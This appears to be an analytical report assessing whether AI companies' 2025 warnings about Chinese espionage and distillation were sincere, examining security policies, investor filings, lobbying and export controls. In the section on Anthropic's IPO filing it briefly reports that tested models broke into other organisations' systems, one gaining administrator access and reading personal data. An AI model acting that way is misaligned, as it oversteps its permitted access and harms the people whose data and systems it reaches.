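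### Breach of contract, theft or espionage?

The milder interpretation is that these companies broke a product's terms of service. That fits a developer that pays for an account and trains on the answers against the seller's rules. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent implied in July 2026 that only some of it is theft. He threatened sanctions against Chinese companies whose covert campaigns "cross the line into IP theft", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

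But several of the campaigns went well beyond a breach of contract. Anthropic says the proxy services used stolen payment cards and login keys belonging to legitimate customers. If so, somebody committed fraud, although the AI company using the accounts may not have known how its reseller got them. Moonshot and DeepSeek also got around a technical protection when they recovered Claude's hidden reasoning.

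A company can hardly claim that the answers it sells to millions of customers are trade secrets, but it might claim this for the reasoning it deliberately conceals. American law generally allows a company to study a rival's product to learn how it works, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a trade secret. A court could therefore decide that a company stole trade secrets by using false accounts to extract hidden reasoning. This would be economic espionage only if the company also meant to benefit the Chinese state. The agencies' claim that Beijing was probably aware does not establish that intent.

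Those who see the cases as confirming the 2025 warnings care less about these legal distinctions. Just Security published an argument that the US has a national security interest in stopping distillation, because Chinese companies can pass what they extract to the military and intelligence services. Distillation also undermines export controls, though less than the theft of weights that Anthropic warned of in its March 2025 paper. If the main worry is that Chinese developers will catch up without paying for the research, it matters little whether they use spies or fake accounts.

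The evidence now supports the companies on this broader worry. Chinese developers have persistently and covertly taken what they could from American models. OpenAI and Anthropic documented this in enough detail that it is hard to believe they invented it, even if some of the figures are wrong.

But Amodei's claim in March 2025 was narrower, because nobody can obtain an algorithmic secret just by collecting Claude's answers. He was probably not thinking of distillation, since five weeks earlier he had declined to judge the reports about DeepSeek.

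The distillation cases make it more likely that Chinese companies would use a stolen training method if someone offered them one. A company willing to use thousands of false accounts to copy a model's answers is unlikely to refuse a useful method because it was stolen. But the cases do not show that anyone has stolen such a method.

The copying also gives a reason to doubt that China had already stolen much. A developer that knew exactly how Anthropic trained Claude to reason would have less need to collect Claude's reasoning millions of times. It might still do so, because good examples are useful alongside the method. One company may also have stolen a method that its Chinese competitors never saw. But the scale of the collecting in summer 2026 suggests that some of the leading Chinese developers lacked something they wanted and could not get it more easily through spies.

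The volume of distillation is also weak evidence of how often spies steal methods. Anthropic could count Alibaba's requests because they had to go through its own systems, but its tools for detecting distillation would not catch a researcher talking to a spy.

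## Did the companies protect themselves as if the warnings were true?

In his warning of 10 March 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic was improving its security under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The updated *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), published three weeks later, contained a stricter security standard that Anthropic was preparing to adopt, but even this standard did not cover attacks by foreign states that specifically targeted the company. It also dealt with the theft of model weights, while Amodei had warned about the theft of algorithmic secrets.

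### Which thieves the policy was meant to stop

The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In March 2025 all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, which requires security that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". Such attackers try many companies and steal from those with weak security, while a state that wanted a particular $100 million secret would be more persistent.

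At ASL-3, Anthropic's policy required it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted methods. The policy excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", whether they used new hacking techniques or a compromised insider. Anthropic left those to ASL-4, and had not yet written the detailed requirements for that level.

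On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard further. In March it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Now it excluded every insider working for a state, as well as anyone who had access to the systems that process weights or could request that access, even if they were acting alone.

| Possible thief of model weights | Covered by ASL-3 on 31 March 2025? | Covered by ASL-3 on 14 May 2025? |
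|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers | Yes | Yes |
| Corporate spies, for example from a rival AI company | Yes | Yes |
| State hackers who attack many companies in the same way | Yes | Yes |
| State hackers who single out Anthropic | No | No |
| Employee acting alone, without access to the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Employee acting alone, with access to the weights | Yes | No |
| Employee working for a foreign state | Partly | No |

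Amodei could have meant several of these by "folks". The standard covered spies sent by a Chinese AI company, but not an Anthropic engineer recruited by Chinese intelligence officers.

Anthropic explained the exclusions by pointing to the policy's purpose of preventing catastrophes. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. A state that already employs weapons experts would gain little from such a model. In May the company added that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. They were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk.

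This is a coherent argument about weapons, but it leaves out another harm. Anthropic had argued to the White House on 6 March that one successful theft of a model could badly damage American export controls. Ten weeks later, its security standard did not require protection against the thieves most likely to cause that damage.

The timing of the May change also looks convenient, because Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it had to meet it. It switched on ASL-3 on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4. A sceptic could conclude that the company changed the rule because it found it could not stop the excluded insiders. In Anthropic's favour, it adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, before it had established that the new model required it. The company may also still try to stop attackers the standard leaves out, even though it does not promise to stop them.

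### Protecting a file and protecting an idea

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls that the company added for ASL-3. The most unusual is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a low limit would make copying them slow enough for someone to notice. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model but only a tenth of a second to copy a 100-kilobyte training recipe.

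Anthropic also required anyone who wanted access to model weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the permission expired automatically. A researcher who has learned the training recipe, however, still knows it after a permission expires.

Other controls protect methods as well as weights. Anthropic allowed only approved software to run on employees' computers. This could have stopped a program like SugarGh0st, which hackers sent to OpenAI's staff in 2024, even if someone opened the attachment carrying it. Anthropic claimed only that the control blocked less sophisticated malware.

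Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2 per cent. That is a serious commitment for a fast-growing company, but it is close to the low end of the range.

Anthropic wrote that its security programme protected its other intellectual property as well as model weights. The clearest evidence is from October 2024, five months before Amodei's warning. According to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned to control which employees could see "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run). It also planned to monitor access to valuable intellectual property, teach employees about insider risk, and regularly sweep its offices for surveillance devices.

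These measures suit the threat Amodei described much better than the ASL-3 standard does, because they cover training methods as well as weights. Anthropic said in October 2024 that many of the measures were already in place, although it called the plans non-binding. NBC DFW reported in March 2025 that the company had since set up two bodies it had promised, an executive risk council and an in-house security team. The report did not confirm that the limits on who could see training techniques were in place.

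A company has good commercial reasons to guard a $100 million secret even if it never publicly promises to, so the lack of a binding rule on algorithmic secrets is weak evidence that Anthropic neglected them. But Amodei had mentioned the policy to his audience as part of the answer to industrial espionage, and its commitments were about a different kind of theft.

Anthropic treated distillation in a similar way. Its original 2023 policy committed it to protecting ASL-2 models against distillation. The company dropped that commitment in October 2024, saying those models were not yet dangerous enough to need it. Sixteen months later, it publicly accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic plainly cared about being copied, but its policy based protections on danger to the public rather than losses to the company.

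### The policy in 2026

The 2025 versions of the policy required Anthropic to pause training if it could not secure a model that needed the ASL-3 security standard. The pause applied to any model at least as capable as the one it could not secure. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, the day after it accused the three Chinese companies. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and regular reports on risk.

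*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, criticizes the rewrite. It reports that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, that the roadmap's goals are non-binding, and that some safeguards became recommendations for everyone. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July it had reached version 3.4, which kept the same overall structure.

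Turning Anthropic's promise into a recommendation for the industry makes some sense if a single company cannot provide the protection alone, or would fall behind by trying. But outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to the promise, so anyone judging how seriously it took theft in late 2026 has to look more at what it did than at what its policy required.

### OpenAI's "tents"

Later in March 2025, OpenAI announced in a post that it was raising its top reward for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000, and that an outside company would stage attacks on its systems. Both measures help against hackers but do little to stop an employee willing to sell a training method.

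In July 2025, the Financial Times described measures at OpenAI that would help guard against such spying. According to SiliconANGLE, the company had adopted a system called "tenting", in which only employees admitted to a project could see its code and data, and they could not discuss it with other colleagues. OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, stricter vetting of staff, and a rule that internal systems stay off the internet unless someone approves a connection. It kept some systems physically separate from outside networks.

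Tenting would have prevented the chat-channel leak that the RAND team imagined, and it fits what OpenAI had learned from the 2023 theft from its staff forum. But researchers cannot build on work they do not know about. A person quoted in the account said employees at first had "everything or nothing", though the company later gave more people access to the projects they needed.

The account comes from unnamed people close to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot check how widely the company applied the measures. Coxon later said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ran background checks, which is hard to reconcile with stricter vetting, though vetting can involve less than a full background check.

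OpenAI's tighter security is also only loosely linked to Chinese spying. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* presents the measures as a response to claims that Chinese rivals had targeted OpenAI, but the only Chinese act it describes is DeepSeek's alleged distillation of OpenAI's models. One person close to the security team said this episode had made the company much more rigorous. American officials had also warned technology start-ups in 2024 that China and other foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data.

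OpenAI added separate measures against distillation, which fingerprint scanners and tents cannot stop. Its other security measures make sense only if the company also feared other kinds of theft, or had learned from DeepSeek's success how valuable its unpublished methods were to a capable rival.

DeepSeek cannot have been the original reason, though, because OpenAI began strengthening its security in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that employees could already discuss o1 only with colleagues who had access to that project, and OpenAI released the first version of o1 four months before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI also made the two best-known security appointments in the article in 2024, when the former general Paul Nakasone joined the board and Dane Stuckey became head of information security. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security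 and were not a response to a specific incident.

By this account, OpenAI, whose chief executive made no public accusation of Chinese espionage in 2025, was taking more visible steps than Anthropic to keep its methods secret. The comparison is uneven because Anthropic published its commitments while anonymous insiders described OpenAI's practice. Anthropic may have had similar restrictions that nobody described to a newspaper.

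The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, like Anthropic's policy, focuses its security levels on preventing the theft of model weights. But the secrets in the Ding case, which Google's parent company would have known about by then, concerned chips and data-centre software. A developer's public safety framework is evidently a poor guide to everything the developer considers worth protecting.

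### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to list its shares on the stock market. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, including by leaving out something important. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had to be more careful than a speaker answering questions on stage about whether they said something "could happen" or "has happened".

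Anthropic's IPO filing described spying as something that could happen. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that hackers, possibly working for a nation-state, could get information about its models and other intellectual property. It also warned that someone could take a job there under a false identity, or that outsiders could pressure an employee to share secrets. In March 2025, Anthropic had asked the White House for nothing aimed directly at insiders, but by October 2026 it considered them important enough to mention to investors.

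Anthropic used firmer language about distillation, telling investors that third parties had already tried to copy or distil its models, according to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). It described model weights as valuable targets for state-sponsored spies, but the Chinese hacking case it cited was the September 2025 campaign against other organisations, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also reports. None of the three accounts of the filing mentions a theft of training methods or a spy's attempt to steal them.

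The contrast suggests that Anthropic knew of cases of distillation, but knew of no theft of methods that it considered important to investors. It probably would not have left out such a theft just to avoid embarrassment, since it disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and that one had gained administrator access and read somebody's personal data.

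A smaller theft could still have gone undisclosed. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. A $100 million secret is about 0.6 per cent of that, so the company might reasonably have judged that losing one would not matter to investors. It also could not have disclosed a theft it had not noticed.

The list of possible spies also doesn't show that Anthropic expected them. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Applying for jobs under false identities is best known as a North Korean tactic, and many American companies have had to deal with it. It is reasonable for a company like Anthropic to warn about insider spies, whether or not it had ever caught one.

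The filing makes it more likely that Amodei's certainty in March 2025 was based on inference. If he had been relying on a serious case of spying at Anthropic, the company would have had a strong legal reason to tell investors about it 19 months later.

### The delayed training run

Anthropic also told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Anthropic warned that such delays could postpone revenue and put it behind its competitors. Diario Popular adds that the company might halt development again if it judged its security inadequate for a model's new abilities.

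On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced what appears to be the same delay. He said it would last at least six weeks, with training to begin in January, and that the company would use the time to work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) as well as security. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

Holding back its next model is better evidence of the company's concern than any of the speeches, because waiting costs money, and a company that used Chinese spies only as a talking point would be unlikely to do it. The reference to intellectual property also suggests that the company was no longer thinking only of the weights.

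But the delay came more than a year and a half after Amodei's warning, and Anthropic had much more to lose by then. Its models had become so good at hacking that an intelligence service would want the models themselves. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Amodei believed in March 2025. It is also impossible to tell how much of the six weeks was for stopping spies and how much was for alignment. Amodei could have given an attempted theft as the reason, but he ruled out any incident.

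### Why a company might warn of spies and still not stop them

The best evidence that Amodei did not believe his own warning is Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard, which excluded state-backed insiders from the threats the standard covers. A company that expected such insiders would more naturally have tightened the standard against them.

But Amodei had never claimed that Anthropic could keep a determined state out without the government's help. If he was right, Anthropic could not have kept a promise to stop Chinese intelligence officers, so excluding them was at least honest. The request for government help would also have made little sense if the company could have managed alone.

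This defence works better for hacking than for insiders. Anthropic needed the government's help to learn which hackers or recruiters were working for China, but it could decide for itself who was allowed to read a training recipe. OpenAI had reportedly been restricting such access since 2024. If Anthropic did not do the same, a lack of government help does not explain why.

Cost may have kept the companies from locking everything down. If strict secrecy slowed a company's research by 10 per cent for a year, the company would lose about 1.2 months of improvements at the rate of progress Amodei described. Those improvements would be worth roughly $129 million on a $1 billion training run, more than one of the $100 million secrets he described. A chief executive could believe the spying was real and still decide that locking everything down would cost more than the thefts.

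The company also bears only part of the loss from a leak. A developer whose method leaks can still use it, and loses only the advantage of having it exclusively. If the method helps China catch up, much of the harm Amodei feared would fall on the United States as a whole. Even a company that fully believed the warning would therefore tend to spend less on secrecy than the country would want, unless the government paid for some of it or required it.

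## What did the companies stand to gain, and does the timing show it?

Anthropic and OpenAI both told the White House in March 2025 that America had to stay ahead of China in AI. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the chips China could buy, while OpenAI wanted relief from state laws and a secure right to train on copyrighted work. If the companies warned about spies mainly to win these policies, the warnings should have supported them and come when they were most useful.

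### What each company wanted

Anthropic's main target was the H20, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China. The H20 is worse than the H100 at pretraining but very good at generating text, which matters for reinforcement learning because the model generates huge numbers of attempts. Anthropic called the H20's exemption from export controls a loophole and asked the government to close it.

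Anthropic also wanted officials to review more orders from countries in the middle tier of the diffusion rule. A buyer there could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) points out that a smuggler could place several orders just under that limit.

These measures would have helped Anthropic commercially. Chinese developers undercut Claude on price, and tighter controls would have left them with fewer chips to train and run their models. Nvidia might also have had more chips left for American buyers. Anthropic risked less than most developers did by annoying Nvidia, because it also used chips from Amazon and Google, both of which had invested in it.

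OpenAI cited China in support of nearly all its policy requests. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills by early March. Lehane argued that companies that joined his proposed partnership should be exempt from such laws, because the laws would hold back American developers while Chinese developers ignored them.

Lehane made a similar argument about copyright. OpenAI wanted the government to back its view that training on other people's work was fair use. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Earlier in the same document, he had criticised the Chinese Communist Party for treating violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". He condemned China's disregard for intellectual property but also cited it as a reason to let American companies train on copyrighted work without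 permission.

OpenAI also suggested keeping Chinese models that violate users' privacy out of data centres in friendly countries. This could have shut a cheap competitor out of some of its best markets.

| Issue | Anthropic's position, March 2025 | OpenAI's position, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Restrict the H20 and spend more on enforcement | Keep existing controls, perhaps adding chips for large-scale inference |
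| Chips for other countries | Review more orders | Remove caps for friendly countries and admit more of them to the top tier |
| State AI laws | No request | Exempt participating companies from laws on frontier models |
| Safety testing | Make it compulsory if evidence shows serious risks to national security | Keep it voluntary |
| Copyright | No request | Protect training as fair use |
| Government customers | Add AI wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video | Approve AI tools faster and pay for custom national security models |

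Both companies later won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. That was fairly small compared with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which CMSWire puts at $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion in July.

### The warnings and the calendar

The table sets the companies' claims about Chinese theft and spying beside the year's funding rounds, contracts and decisions in Washington.

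| Date in 2025 | Claims about Chinese theft or spying | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | – | The Biden administration announces the diffusion rule |
| 20 January | – | DeepSeek releases R1; President Trump takes office |
| 29 January | OpenAI says DeepSeek may have distilled its models | – |
| 5 February | Amodei discusses the theft of models on ChinaTalk | – |
| 6 February | – | The White House invites proposals for its AI Action Plan |
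| 3 March | – | Anthropic raises $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion |
| 6 March | Anthropic warns the White House about the theft of models | – |
| 10 March | Amodei says he is sure people are trying to steal secrets | – |
| 13 March | OpenAI mentions economic espionage by China | – |
| 15 March | – | The White House's deadline for proposals |
| 31 March | – | OpenAI announces a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion |
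| 15 April | – | Nvidia discloses that it now needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| 13 May | – | The Trump administration announces the repeal of the diffusion rule |
| 16 June | – | OpenAI wins its defence contract |
| Early July | Press reports link OpenAI's tighter security to Chinese rivals | – |
| 14 July | – | Anthropic wins its defence contract; Nvidia says it will resume H20 sales to China |
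| 23 July | – | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 2 September | – | Anthropic raises $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion |
| 4 September | Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled customers, partly to prevent distillation | – |
| 2 October | – | A sale of employees' shares values OpenAI at $500 billion |
| 13 November | Anthropic reports that Chinese hackers used Claude | – |
| 18 November | – | Microsoft and Nvidia agree to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic |
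| 2 December | Chhabra accuses Chinese companies of distillation | – |
| 8 December | – | Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China |
| 11 December | – | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |

Amodei gave his March warning five days before the White House's deadline for proposals and a week after Anthropic announced a funding round, too late to help with that round. Froman had asked him about Anthropic's proposals to the White House, which is enough to explain why he brought up espionage then. It does not explain why Anthropic had included theft in those proposals, so the timing does not establish his motive.

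Eight of the nine claims in the table came within a week of one of the other events. But 211 of the 365 days in 2025 were that close to one, so nine claims made on random days would have produced about five such matches. Three of the eight matches also fell within the same few days in March, when the companies were answering the same request from the White House.

A better test is whether Anthropic talked about espionage most when the argument would have been most useful. In July, the administration reversed its restrictions on the H20 chip, a serious defeat for Anthropic. The company objected publicly but does not appear to have made any new claim about stolen methods. If it had regarded espionage mainly as an argument for chip controls, July would have been the time to use it.

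The warnings also brought Anthropic little. By the end of the year, the administration had repealed the diffusion rule and was preparing to let Nvidia sell China a better chip than the H20. OpenAI did somewhat better, because Trump's December order supported its position on state laws, although an executive order cannot repeal them.

### What researchers made of the China argument

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, studied the 10,068 replies that the White House published. They read 45 closely and used a language model to sort the full set by type of organisation and by outlook, such as "Accelerationist" or "National Security Hawk". In a comparison, two models gave the same organisation type about 99 per cent of the time and the same outlook about 85 per cent of the time. They concluded that technology companies broadly agreed on American leadership and light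 regulation but differed on much else. They described Anthropic's stance as protectionist and OpenAI's as accelerationist.

The study is a useful guide to what companies asked for, but it cannot show why. The researchers told the model to label a reply "National Security Hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. A company that feared China and one that mentioned China to please the White House would both have got that label. The study also quotes Anthropic as warning that one theft could "collapse" the export control regime, but Anthropic wrote only that a theft could significantly harm the regime.

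Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is more critical of the companies. He argues that they and politicians use the race with China to promote what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He objects, among other things, that a lead gained this way does not last. By his account, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

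Abiri's criticism fits OpenAI and Google well, as both asked the federal government to override state laws. It fits Anthropic less well. He quotes Anthropic as urging the government to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but leaves out the next words, "at the federal agencies". Anthropic was talking about how the government buys and uses AI, not the rules for developers. In the same paper, it said that developers like itself should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security.

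AI executives had been using the China argument for years before 2025. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives often presented competition with China as a reason to trust American companies with AI. DeepSeek's success later made the argument more persuasive.

Some researchers think the argument is dangerous as well as convenient. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost exclusively in the West by people who stand to benefit. On this view, the real race is between American companies. Telling US officials that China is close behind could persuade them to drop safety rules, and could persuade Chinese leaders that they have to race too.

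Abiri shares the worry but finds similar, though not identical, rhetoric in Beijing, where Xi Jinping ordered officials as early as 2018 to seize the high ground in core AI technologies. The same work that quotes the critic also includes an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, all of which came back to the subject of China. Companies may have encouraged the rivalry, but neither government needed them to start it.

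The critics' objection also applies only partly to a warning about spies. A company can want better protection for its secrets without wanting to abandon safety rules, and Amodei wanted a lead over China partly so that America could slow down without falling behind. But such a warning could still make a safety agreement harder to reach if it makes each government more suspicious of the other.

There are signs that Anthropic adapted its language to the new administration. *Platformer's America crafts an AI action plan* noted that Anthropic used the word "safety" only in connection with the government's AI Safety Institute, and compared the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. Anthropic was still worried about dangerous models, but it presented them as a national security problem because Trump's officials were more likely to listen. It may have emphasised foreign theft for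 the same reason. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, criticised the major AI companies' lobbying and, in *The White House AI Action Plan*, urged them to make it consistent with their public statements about safety.

### Nvidia and the "tall tales"

At the end of April 2025, Anthropic published its comments on the diffusion rule, which was due to take effect two weeks later. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should focus on innovation rather than "tell tall tales" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*).

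Smugglers had used both live lobsters and a fake baby bump to hide hardware, according to the *Tom's Hardware* article "Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters". But the baby bump had concealed ordinary computer processors, not the AI chips that the diffusion rule covered. Anthropic's more important claim was that documented smuggling cases had involved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

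Nvidia had at least as much at stake as Anthropic. It had just warned investors that the new restrictions on the H20 would cost it up to $5.5 billion. In May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). In December, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

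Anthropic had a commercial motive for its claims about smuggling, but it was closer to the truth than its critic. Outsiders could check this because Anthropic had described cases that journalists could look up, whereas Amodei had described no such cases of espionage.

The quarrel did not do Anthropic lasting harm. In November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company, alongside a separate investment by Microsoft. Anthropic's support for chip controls may therefore have been less of a sacrifice than it looked in May.

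### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

In October, David Sacks, then Trump's White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company influences the rules meant to restrain it so that they work to its advantage. One way is to support rules that it can easily afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot.

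Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark and complaining about state AI laws, which he said were hurting start-ups. He did not mention espionage, but his accusation is relevant because a company that exaggerates one danger to get the rules it wants might exaggerate another.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (The Decoder). A week later, Amodei stressed that he agreed with Vice President Vance that the country should make the most of AI's benefits (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

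A stronger reply is that the best-known state law Anthropic supported, California's SB 53, would do little to hurt start-ups. Its main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which included Anthropic but almost none of the small companies Sacks said he was defending. Sacks also had interests of his own, having made his career as a venture capitalist investing in such companies.

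The charge is more plausible for chip controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But if Anthropic was trying to manipulate the administration, it did so clumsily, because it annoyed a government that was also its customer by repeatedly opposing chip sales the president had approved. Sacks repeated the accusation on his podcast in August 2026, after he had left office, according to Fortune (2026).

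### What Anthropic gave up

On 10 March, before either man mentioned espionage, Froman told Amodei that a cynic would say Anthropic's talk of its mission was marketing, and asked for examples that proved otherwise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Amodei replied that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure the model was safe. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences. This is a good example of Anthropic putting caution before sales, but it has no connection with China.

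His support for export controls is more relevant, because it predates the panic over DeepSeek. In his January essay, Amodei mentioned an article he had written a few weeks earlier with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, arguing for stronger controls. At that point, DeepSeek had released V3 but not R1. In July 2023, when no Chinese company was close to competing with Claude, Amodei had told a Senate subcommittee that America should secure its AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the models on companies' servers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that he pressed for restrictions particularly after DeepSeek's success, but he had not adopted the position because of it.

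Amodei's remark that thieves "may be succeeding" was also an odd thing to say purely for gain, because he was suggesting to investors that a competitor might be getting for free what they were paying Anthropic to develop. His accompanying boast about $100 million secrets was of little benefit by comparison, since that was less than 0.2 per cent of the company's valuation. But Amodei did not say that Anthropic itself had lost anything, and he was asking the government for help, so the remark was less damaging to him than admitting a break-in would have been.

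Anthropic made the clearest sacrifice on 4 September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in China, and *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported country. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude for military purposes. It also said they could distil Claude and use the results to compete with American companies, a commercial reason as well as a security one.

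An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to *Semafor's Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that means $200 million to $300 million a year, it was about 4 to 7 per cent of the company's annualised revenue in July. It was also at least as much as Anthropic could earn from its entire defence contract, so the company is unlikely to have given up the money just to please the Pentagon, unless it expected far more government work later.

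The real loss was probably smaller than the executive's figure, which was for revenue, not profit. Anthropic was still unprofitable. It was also short of computing power, so it could sell other customers some of what its Chinese customers had been using. It could afford the loss more easily than a week earlier because it had just announced the $13 billion funding round, as RTÉ reported. Some Chinese companies also got around the ban, according to *The Free Press Journal*'s "Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban".

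Even after these deductions, Anthropic gave up sales that its competitors were apparently willing to keep. In 2026 it described itself as the only frontier developer that refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies outside China. Giving up those sales is good evidence that its leaders sincerely feared China. It is much weaker evidence about the theft of training methods, because customers who use Claude never see those methods.

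In March 2025 Anthropic also asked for export restrictions on certain model weights. Such a rule would have restricted Anthropic little at the time, though the request looked like a sacrifice, because the company kept its weights private. It would mainly have hurt companies that publish theirs. Carvão and colleagues report that Meta, one of those companies, told the White House that restrictions on open weights would help China.

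Anthropic soon faced export controls itself, however. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported that the June 2026 restrictions on the company's models could harm the financial prospects of the American AI industry, whose valuations depended on selling its best models worldwide. A company that tells the government its models are too valuable to fall into foreign hands risks having their export restricted.

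### Why OpenAI said less about spies

Tech Brew (2025) wrote that China "looms large" in the submissions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI relied most heavily on the argument about China, but it said very little about Chinese espionage, even after a phishing attack on its own staff.

OpenAI's interests may explain this. The obvious response to a fast competitor is to free American companies from rules and help them build more data centres, which is what OpenAI wanted. A government worried about Chinese theft might instead impose security standards, insist on stricter vetting of staff and hesitate to let companies put their best technology in data centres abroad, all of which OpenAI would have found inconvenient.

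Anthropic had less to fear from that response. It was already asking for new security standards and wanted stricter chip export controls. A warning about theft also fit its case for those controls, because a stolen method is far less useful to a developer without the chips to use it.

Commercial interest therefore seems to have influenced which Chinese threat each company emphasised. That is a reason to discount Amodei's warning somewhat, since the subject suited his company, Anthropic, better than it suited OpenAI. It is also a reason not to treat OpenAI's reticence as a sign that there was little to worry about, since OpenAI could have been just as concerned about spies and still have preferred to talk to Washington about something else.
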